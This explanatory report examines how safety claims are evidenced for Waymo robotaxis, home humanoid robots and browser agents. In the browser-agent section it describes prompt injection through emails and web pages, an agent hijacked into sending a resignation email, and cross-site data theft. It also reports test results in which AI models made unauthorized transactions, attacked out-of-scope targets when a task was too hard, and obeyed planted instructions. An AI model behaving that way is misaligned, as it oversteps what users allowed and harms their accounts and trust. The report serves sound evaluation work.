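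That estimate is about how bad a crash is once it happens, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, but a company claiming its passengers are safer would still need to publish miles driven with passengers separately, which Waymo doesn't do.

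Analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo's page leaves out freeways because the company has too few miles on them, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The evidence therefore supports a claim about surface streets in these cities, but it is of little use for judging safety on, for example, mountain roads in winter.

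The human benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because those drivers are on its streets, but a sober, careful person deciding whether to take a Waymo needs a comparison with careful drivers. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Limiting the comparison to newer cars therefore made little difference, but the study didn't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

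### Deaths and the RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the answer is about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

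By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles, just short of that distance, and they drive millions more each week. But the formula gives that distance only for a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man in one of the other vehicles died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the company's method counts crashes regardless of fault. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and after two, to 578 million.

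RAND's benchmark isn't a good match for Waymo either, because it counts people killed on all American roads, not vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets. Teoh and colleagues' data are a closer match. Human drivers in their four cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have about six involvements in 271.3 million miles. A fleet only as good as human drivers would have a 0.25% chance of having none over that distance, so a record of zero would be convincing. It would have a 6% chance of having two or fewer, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

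Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths with those involving human drivers, and it reports deaths only as part of its serious-injury category. It is right that the miles are too few, but it could still publish the number of fatal crashes beside the miles driven so that readers can see how little they can conclude from it.

Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes more miles than showing it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement. Their formula gives about 1.1 billion miles for a fleet that halves the rate. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 1.1 billion in a little over four years.

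Simulation is a quicker way to get evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people make, but the test can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make, because the set included no such crashes.

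Miles driven can provide enough evidence for safety claims about common outcomes. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show an injury rate no worse than the reported human rate. Waymo's fleet has now driven enough miles to show that it has fewer injury, airbag-deployment and serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets.

### Which software the miles belong to

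Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and several kinds of car. Waymo pools them because splitting them up would leave samples too small to show much, and because most of the miles are recent, with about four fifths driven after 2024. Researchers who study automatic braking similarly pool data from several manufacturers.

Pooled mileage can show whether Waymo's service has been safer than human driving so far, but it is weaker evidence about the version someone will ride in tomorrow. If Waymo put new software in its whole fleet, it would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such crashes is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. At the pace of spring 2026, that would take about four weeks. The same test for fatal crashes would require about 136 million miles without one, or eight months,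 and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

The pooled results have been stable, which is somewhat reassuring. The reduction in pedestrian injuries was 92% in the 56.7-million-mile study, according to Waymo, and is 93% now. But a bad update could double the rate of some rare crash for a month without noticeably changing the pooled results. A safety claim about new software therefore has to rest on testing before release rather than on mileage. Waymo says it tests each release against set criteria before using it, as part of its safety case.

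### Failures that crash rates miss

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. This is dangerous even when nobody is hurt, but a table of injuries would not include those cases. Witnesses and cameras on the buses caught the violations. Earlier in 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Those counted as crashes but were too minor to affect the injury rate.

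The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. One such crash is compatible with 93% fewer pedestrian injuries, but it can still expose a fault that would not show up in an average over five cities, such as driving too fast past parked cars near a school.

Two competitors' programs each ended after a single crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023, a car from General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A human driver might have done no better at avoiding the first impact, but would probably have noticed a person under the car. A company can test for this kind of failure with a dummy on a closed track, and no plausible number of miles driven can replace that test.

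### Why this evidence exists

Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Without it, Waymo could have chosen which crashes to count. The order does not require companies to report miles driven, and IIHS notes that Waymo is the only one that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates, and Waymo's results are not evidence of whether those companies' cars are safe.

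The reports need a lot of work because companies hide parts of their descriptions and several may file on the same crash. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. The gap arose because owners send a tow truck whenever an automated car can't resume driving itself, not because the automated cars suffered more damage. A researcher who used towing as a sign of severity would badly overestimate how severe their crashes were. In June 2025 the government raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. This should make comparisons easier, but it also removes small incidents that might have given early warning of a fault.

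Waymo's limited operating area allowed comparison with local human drivers, and its gradual expansion kept the early risk small. Its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. It opened service in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Expanding gradually let Waymo collect evidence after launch, which addressed RAND's objection that no test fleet could drive far enough beforehand. This exposed the public to risk while Waymo collected the evidence, but very few people were exposed in 2020, and a high injury rate would have become obvious within a few million miles.

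Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government require mileage reports by month and location, and that companies separate driverless miles from supervised ones. Waymo can currently stop publishing its miles at any time, and would be most likely to do so after a bad quarter.

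## Humanoid robots sold for the home

Makers of home humanoids already advertise their robots as safe, although the robots have spent very little time in homes. Unlike Waymo, these makers also have no long public record of human performance to compare their robots with.

### What the makers offer and claim

The Californian company 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025. NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised the first American deliveries in 2026 and other markets from 2027. It also called NEO "the safest, most affordable, and most capable humanoid on earth".

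1X would need injury rates for NEO and its rivals to support the word "safest", but it had not delivered any NEOs to customers when it made the claim.

1X makes more specific claims on its product page. It describes NEO as "Soft and Safe" and its surface as "entirely pinch proof", because a soft covering keeps fingers out of the joints. It also lists a head injury score below 250 but doesn't describe the test.

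Accounts differ on whether 1X's customers have their robots yet. Contrary Research's *1X*, a company profile for investors, reports that the first consumer deployments have started. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 3 November 2026) still called NEO "upcoming", though some 1X employees were using a spare robot head to control their televisions.

Figure, another Californian company, promotes its robots for household work such as cleaning a kitchen, and *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows one tidying a living room. When Figure introduced its third model in October 2025, it pointed to foam around the pinch points, soft textile covers and a battery that had passed UN38.3, an international test of whether lithium batteries are safe to transport. Passing that test reveals little about whether the battery is safe to charge in a hallway every night for five years.

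Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of its Optimus robot to late 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk cited problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI.

### The people operating the robots

A Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before its launch. Fortune (2025) reported that every task it performed for her was done by remote control and that the robot sometimes falls over. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the voice that came from the robot: "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

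1X says NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a 1X employee to guide it through chores it doesn't know. AINews reports that these operators work in the United States, that the owner must consent to each session, and that lights on the robot's head change color while someone else is in control. Owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere, using a phone and a virtual reality headset. Børnich, the chief executive, said after the Journal's test that he hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot" in 2026.

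Remote operators may well make a robot safer, and the head of another robot company has said homes will need them for that reason. But they make it hard to judge the software alone, as did the staff who corrected Therabot's replies. 1X should therefore report autonomous and remotely controlled hours separately. It should also test what NEO does if the connection drops while it is holding a pan.

Promotional videos are little help in determining whether a robot is acting autonomously. Token Runner tried to check ten videos from six makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, a fourth was partly labeled, and five had no such label. Token Runner could not check the remaining video.

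Figure has published one of the more informative tests. In September 2026 it reported that its newest model succeeded in 56% of attempts at tasks in 30 homes it had never encountered, up from 9% without a new form of training. An attempt sensibly counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety, but the 44% that failed could therefore include both dropped socks and near collisions. A buyer would learn more about safety from the number of attempts that people had to stop. Even if that number were zero, dangerous moments could still occur in up to 10% of similar homes, according to the rule of three.

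### How hard a robot may touch someone

The best-known limits on contact between robots and people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for factory robots that work beside people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) moved its content into the main industrial robot standard in 2025. The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the robot squeezes it or briefly knocks it:

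| Body part | Squeeze (newtons) | Brief impact (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | None set |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | None set |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 |

The specification also limits pressure, because a fingertip hurts more than a flat palm pressed with the same force. Researchers derived the pressure limits by pressing on 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The limits were not designed for children or frail people. An 85-year-old's skin can tear at a pressure that a warehouse worker would barely notice. A toddler's head is about level with a standing robot's hands, and under the specification, designers should prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably can.

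It also gives a formula for how fast a robot may move near someone:

v = F / √(kμ)

F is the impact limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the person. The specification treats the chest as a 40 kg mass with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter. If the robot's arm has an effective mass of 2 kg, μ = 1/(1/40 + 1/2) ≈ 1.9 kg, and the highest permitted speed is about 1.3 meters per second.

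1X lists a top hand speed of 8 meters per second for NEO. For that speed to be acceptable under the formula, padding would have to make the contact about 39 times softer. The software may keep the hands much slower near people. If so, 1X could publish that lower limit and the forces it measured at that speed. A laboratory can measure these forces in an afternoon by having the robot hit a pad with sensors in it.

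NEO's head injury score needs a similar explanation. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) was developed for car crashes. Engineers measure the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), average it over a short interval of T seconds, and calculate:

HIC = T × (average acceleration)^2.5

The score is calculated over the interval that gives the highest result. An average of 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives a score of about 250. American crash tests allow 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old, so a score below 250 is encouraging. But if NEO fell on a baby lying on the floor, the floor would hold the baby's head in place. The head would hardly accelerate, so the score could be low even if the skull was crushed.

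### Pinching, falling, fire and bad decisions

A tester can check for pinching by pushing rods the size of a toddler's finger into every joint as it moves through its full range, then repeating the test after the fabric has been washed fifty times. This could support 1X's claim about NEO's joints, but it wouldn't cover a finger caught between the robot's hand and a drawer it is closing.

Falls are the hazard that most distinguishes humanoids from older home robots. A 66-pound robot of NEO's height releases about 250 joules when it falls, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 2.5 meters. If it topples like a pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 meters per second. A robot can soften a fall by bending its knees if it still has power.

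Cutting the power, the usual emergency response, makes this worse. A factory arm is normally safest with the power off and its brakes holding it, but a robot that has to balance will collapse. NEO's joints are also easy to push by hand, which helps if it bumps into someone but probably means that its legs fold when the motors stop. Testers can cut the power while the robot is standing, climbing a step or carrying its maximum load of 55 pounds, and record where it lands and how hard. These tests don't measure how often it will trip over obstacles in a home, such as a dog.

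Battery fires are easier to test for, because a battery behaves much the same in a laboratory as in a kitchen. NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours, more than those of many electric bicycles, and the robot plugs itself in, possibly while everyone is asleep. Laboratories can overcharge, crush, heat and short-circuit the battery. They should also test batteries from robots that have fallen many times.

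The most difficult hazard to test for is a wrong action by the AI model. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single learned system that controls the legs, torso, head, arms and individual fingers. A robot like this can move gently and still put a hot pan within a child's reach. 1X advertises that NEO can open the door for guests, so it could also let a toddler out.

Testers can set up a mock home with these traps and run each one hundreds of times, but they can only include traps they have thought of. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports Erikk Cass's view that by the time a robot needs collision avoidance, an earlier decision has already gone wrong. Cass thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in learning from such failures. His company, iMerit, sells data services to AI developers, so it would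 benefit if they agreed with him.

### The lawsuit against Figure

On 21 November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California. According to Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, he alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

According to the law firm DDG's summary, the complaint cites impact tests of the company's second model, the F.02, that showed forces far above those needed to break an adult's skull. Gruendel also describes a near miss with a malfunctioning robot. He alleges that after he prepared a safety roadmap for prospective investors, Figure "gutted" a safety plan in the same month it closed an investment round. Notebookcheck reports that he suggested this could amount to fraudulent misrepresentation.

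Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court", as Kalil quotes it in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

A court will have to decide why Figure dismissed him, but Figure could more easily settle the argument about force by publishing its impact tests, including the speeds and the part of the robot that struck the sensor. Those results would apply only to the F.02. Figure designed its next model with homes in mind, so it would have to repeat the tests on that model with its foam and fabric in place. A strong robot isn't necessarily dangerous, because software or hardware can limit the force it uses near people. It is more important to test whether those limits still work when the main software fails.

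### The kick in Xinjiang

In early June 2026, a G1 humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked a small boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. He doubled over but was not seriously hurt. His mother said that staff were slow to react, according to *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) gives the G1's weight as roughly 70 pounds, close to NEO's.

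It is unclear who or what was controlling the robot. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reports that the boy's parents said staff were operating it. Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026) describes a martial arts routine of the kind operators program in advance, and says the boy had leaned in close. In either case, nothing stopped the kick when a child came within reach.

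Lim estimates the force of a G1 kick at about 100 newtons, which is probably too low. That is about the weight of a 10 kg object, and less than half of what the factory limits allow for a brief knock to an adult's abdomen. If a leg with an effective mass of 3 kg hits someone at 5 meters per second and stops in 20 milliseconds, the average force is 750 newtons. Those inputs are guesses, but they show why a force figure should be reported with a speed and a stopping time.

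Someone could have foreseen the accident. Lim reports that another G1 had already injured a child at a festival in March by swinging its arm during a dance. An organizer could have started the routine, pushed a child-sized dummy toward the robot and watched whether it stopped. These are the nearest documented injuries, so any credible test of a home humanoid should simulate a child walking up to it while it is moving. However, performing differs from housework, and we can't estimate from one kick how often NEO would hurt anyone.

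### Standards and who checks them

No American agency has to approve a home robot's safety before it goes on sale. The main standards are at different stages, and only the European one is law:

| Standard | Scope | Status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including servant robots in homes | Published in 2014, with a wider revision in preparation since | Private certifiers, if the maker asks |
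| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively keep their balance | In drafting | Nobody yet |
| UL 3300 | Service, information, education and entertainment robots | In use in North America | UL Solutions and other laboratories, if the maker asks |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Usually the maker, with outside assessment for some machine learning |

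ISO 13482 is the safety standard that most closely fits a home humanoid. It covers batteries, collisions and instability, and lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard. But it predates the sale of robots run by large learned models. One of the first products certified under it was Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed that partly detaches to become a wheelchair. Certifying a machine like that involves assessing far fewer autonomous decisions than certifying a robot that cooks.

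ISO 25785-1 should eventually specify what a balancing robot ought to do when its power fails. Koetsier wrote in October 2026 that standards for humanoids working without fences were nowhere near ready. Even when ISO finishes this one, it will cover industrial settings, where employers can train workers and keep children out, rather than homes.

UL 3300 is more practical for a company that wants to sell soon, because laboratories can already test against it. It is strongest on familiar hazards such as electric shock, fire and moving parts. A maker whose robot passes should say that it passed UL 3300 and which version of the robot and software the laboratory examined, but should not call it "certified safe", because that would claim more than the laboratory found.

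Under the EU Machinery Regulation, makers of most machines will assess their own products and attach the CE mark themselves. They need an outside assessor, called a notified body, when a system with "self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A robot that relies on a learned model to detect children and stop could fall under this rule. If the learned model only chose which chores to do, and a simpler circuit handled stopping, the maker could probably assess the robot itself. The maker could also argue that a model frozen before sale no longer evolves.

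That division makes some sense, because engineers can test a simple stopping circuit thoroughly. But the circuit wouldn't intervene if a robot gently set a hot pan down in the wrong place. 1X plans to expand beyond the United States in 2027, so NEO may be one of the first home humanoids for which regulators have to interpret the rule.

### Thirty million hours

To claim that its robot causes fewer than one serious injury per 10 million hours of use, a company would need about 30 million hours without a serious injury, by the rule of three. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would take 375 days to reach that total. One serious injury in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 593 days. If remote operators were in control half of the time, collecting enough hours to support a claim about the autonomous robot would take twice as long.

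A target of one serious injury per 10 million hours isn't especially strict, because a million robots working eight hours a day would still seriously injure about 290 people a year.

Nobody has a fleet of that size working in homes. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand are doing work. Customers bought most of the others for entertainment. Three thousand working robots would need almost three and a half years to reach 30 million hours. Because they come from competing makers and have different hands, motors and software, a buyer would learn little about any one model from their combined hours.

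Until those hours exist, a company can break an injury into steps and measure the steps that happen more often. Take falls. Suppose someone is within reach of the robot 5% of the time, and that tests with dummies suggest 1% of falls onto a person cause serious injury. A robot that falls once every 5,000 hours would then seriously injure someone this way at a rate of:

1/5,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1 per 10 million hours

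To show that falls are at least that rare, the company needs about 15,000 hours without a fall. A hundred robots could do this in 19 days. The company would also have to make similar estimates for burns, pinches and other hazards, and the total would have to stay within the target.

The weak point is that the multiplication assumes falls are no more likely when someone is nearby. Toddlers pull on things, and if a robot is ten times as likely to fall with a child hanging from its leg, an average taken over empty rooms will badly understate the danger. The company should therefore measure falls while a weighted dummy pulls on the robot, leans on it and gets under its feet.

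A regulator or a large retailer could reasonably ask for the following before the first sale:

- contact forces at the highest speeds the software allows near people, measured on dummies of children and frail adults as well as healthy adults
- power-cut tests in the robot's least stable positions
- battery tests on worn and dropped units
- staged-home tests that outsiders design and the maker hasn't seen

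The company could do all of these without a fleet. It could then start with a few hundred homes without young children, much as Waymo began with a few cars in one city, and record the number of falls, unplanned contacts and operator takeovers per thousand hours. Its advertising would have to be limited to the same kind of home.

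## Browser agents and published attack success rates

Browser agents are much cheaper to test than home robots, and their makers usually report the result as an attack success rate. These rates depend heavily on who attacked the agent and how, which makes them less reliable than crash statistics.

### Why a logged-in agent is exposed

When someone signs in to a bank or email account, the website treats later clicks from that browser as theirs, even if an agent makes them. The agent also has to read the pages it visits, including text that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is possible because the agent's language model may mistake that text for instructions from the user.

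OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser, lists emails, calendar invites, shared documents and forums as places where an agent could encounter injected instructions. A hijacked agent could forward private email, send money or delete files. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

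OpenAI's automated attacker found that weakness, and the company updated Atlas in response. The post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update. OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and advises people to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. A company whose safety claim depends on users following that advice should say so.

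The same-origin policy limits the damage a malicious website can do in a browser by stopping it from reading other sites' pages. An agent that can see both sites may carry information between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They stole data across sites through Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same theft, which could work there if a prompt injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made the agents safer but less useful.

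OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by April. OpenAI's objection is partly fair, because the study doesn't measure how often injections succeed. But it shows how much an attacker gains when one succeeds, which attack success rates don't measure. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were most wary of Claude for Chrome because it is a browser extension with unusually broad powers. Anthropic publishes detailed attack success rates for its browser products, but a reader who saw only those would miss this risk.

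### The rates makers publish

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a test of attacks in 129 web environments that the company had kept out of training, with ten attempts in each. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. When Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. At least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of environments without safeguards and in 3.9% with them.

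Its successor, Opus 5, did better. In July, Anthropic reported that 3.7% of attempts succeeded against it without safeguards and none succeeded with "auto mode", which scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and separately blocks actions that look dangerous. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* shows how quickly such a result can turn into a much broader claim.

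The attacks were probably the same, because both cards give identical rates for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. If so, Opus 5 faced attacks aimed at a model two releases older. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". It used to report results from a public contest in which outsiders attacked its latest model, but it was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. It has since released Opus 5.5, which has its own card.

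Claude Cowork, the app in the test, always scans incoming text, but auto mode is optional. Neither July figure applies to people who leave auto mode off, because they have more protection than the 3.7% figure reflects and less than the 0% figure reflects. The card gives no browser attack success rate for them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra's defenses, so part of the improvement may be specific to that attacker. Gray Swan, which develops tests of AI systems, ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time.

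On 22 September OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, and described its resistance to prompt injection as substantially improved. In another test in the card, a simulated message board contained instructions to misbehave. Astra never followed them, while GPT-6 Sol did in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did in 52%. A seller that advertises an agent as "powered by GPT-6" should therefore name the specific model.

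A week later OpenAI launched "dots", agents that work unattended across a user's email, messages and browser. OpenAI sent the agents 16,600 attack emails over 100 runs, and none succeeded. In a further 2,638 attempts, GPT-Red revised its email after seeing how the agent had responded, and these all failed too.

Human testers found attacks that worked. OpenAI tightened the rules on when dots must ask permission, but still launched dots with some "known vulnerabilities", arguing that the attacks needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. That decision may be reasonable, but an advertisement that mentioned only the 16,600 failed emails would still be misleading.

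### Why the rates cannot be ranked

All of these results are for agents with safeguards on:

| Agent | Attacks | Attempts | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated, in a browser | 100 per environment | 1.4% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | From professional testers, in a browser | 10 per environment | 0.5% of attempts, 3.9% of environments |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Automated, on a whole desktop | 200 per scenario | 5.1% of attempts, 57% of scenarios |
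| Claude Opus 5 | From professional testers, in a browser | 10 per environment | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collection, in several settings | 15 per scenario | 8.5% chance of at least one success |

The last two rows come from different attacks in different settings, and one counts single attempts while the other combines 15, so we can't conclude from them that Opus 5 is far safer than Astra.

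An attack success rate can depend more on the choice of attacker than on the choice of agent. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. A company that used only the human testers could have published a rate about one-sixth as high for the same model.

Attack success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat praised the Opus 4.8 card for separating its results by setting, which it said other cards don't do. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 range from 0.08% of attempts in a browser with auto mode to 95% of coding scenarios without safeguards. Reasoning before acting made the model easier to attack in the browser but harder to attack when coding, so even the direction of an effect may not carry over from one setting to another.

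"With safeguards" has no fixed meaning. The May card gives an attack success rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser, and the July card gives 0.08% for the same model after Anthropic switched to auto mode. Makers also choose which attacks to count. In May, Anthropic left out attacks that the agent never saw, which is sensible because an agent that failed to reach the page containing an attack would otherwise be counted as having resisted it.

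Developers replace their tests as models improve. Using an earlier automated attacker, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Opus 4.8 scored close to zero on that kind of test, so Anthropic built a harder one, which produced a rate of 31.5%. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable than Opus 4.5.

Companies can report different attack success rates for the same model on a shared benchmark. Anthropic reports that a Gray Swan attack had a 20.0% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. The seven-point difference is almost as large as Astra's entire score. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from early 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810, including later ones.

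### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also misuse an account when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with unclear instructions and complicated permissions. Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests without rules on when to ask the user first, and in 4.3% with them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same kind of rules cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so they don't predict how often this will happen in ordinary shopping, but they show how much a confirmation step can help.

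OpenAI also tested whether its models cheat when a task is too hard. It gave them very difficult hacking problems, without its usual safeguards, and planted easier targets in parts of the test system they had not been asked to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the easier targets in 59.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%, while the three GPT-6 models never did.

OpenAI ran this test only on its own models, so the results don't compare it with other developers. OpenAI also warns that a clean result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. Cheating and prompt injection are separate problems, since an agent that never takes shortcuts might still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

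### From one attempt to a hundred

A rate of 0.5% per attempt sounds low, but attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

Opus 4.8's results without safeguards show that repeated attack attempts are not independent. If each attempt had an independent 31.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed in about 98% of environments, but the actual figure was 62.8%. Attacks succeeded repeatedly in some environments and never in others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in a Gray Swan test, where the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have reached 99%.

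Whether this clustering makes the agent safer depends on which scenario the attacker targets. In Anthropic's desktop test, automated attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15. All of these successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, which had a success rate of about 7.5%. The formula above would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 42% chance of succeeding at least once in any scenario. In the vulnerable scenario, the chance would be over 99.9%, even if attempts within it were independent. In each of the other 13, all 200 attempts failed.

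Attackers also learn from their failures, but Anthropic points out that real attackers don't usually know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The 39% could therefore be too high or too low.

The danger to users also depends on how often their agents encounter attacks. Suppose a million people each have an agent that reads 50 pages a day, and one page in 10,000 contains an attack. Each agent would encounter about 1.8 attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.5%, attackers would hijack roughly 9,000 agents a year. The hijackings would probably come in bursts, because a planted instruction that works on one agent is likely to work on many others running the same software.

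### What a clean test proves

A result of no successful attacks is harder to interpret than it looks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures its value with a likelihood ratio. Suppose a system either does harm on a share p of prompts or is twice as safe and does harm on p/2. The ratio compares how probable a clean result is in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

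Here n is the number of independent prompts. A ratio of 1 means the test provides no evidence, and a ratio close to 0 means it strongly favors the safer possibility.

Many researchers use AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If p is 1%, a clean result on all 520 has a ratio of 0.07, so someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give the more dangerous one a probability of about 7%. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%, so a perfect score provides almost no evidence when the harm is this rare.

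Kaur also calculates how often a dangerous system would pass by luck. At a harm rate of 1%, a tester needs 299 prompts to keep that chance below 5%, which agrees with the rule of three. At 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 prompts, and a system would complete 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time. At 0.01%, the tester needs 29,956 prompts.

Testers can get better evidence by running a larger test or by using more skilled attackers. Suppose a skilled attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11, and the probability that the agent is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%.

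If the campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe agents and 85% of safe ones, one failure would lower the probability that the agent is unsafe only to 40%. Five such failures would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the more selective campaign. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a campaign a good test. The rates in these examples are invented. Real rates are hard to estimate, especially for safe agents, because someone first has to establish that the agents are safe.

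Makers can show that their attacks work by running them on an agent known to be vulnerable. Anthropic's attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards in 81 of 129 environments, so Opus 5's clean result can't be dismissed as the product of attacks that never work. OpenAI's card gives no comparable result for the emails OpenAI sent to dots, so the dots' clean record is harder to evaluate.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. When an attacker adjusts each attempt after seeing the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. By that standard, OpenAI's 2,638 revised emails count as 100 trials. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is then about 3% of campaigns, compared with 0.11% if each email counts as an independent trial.

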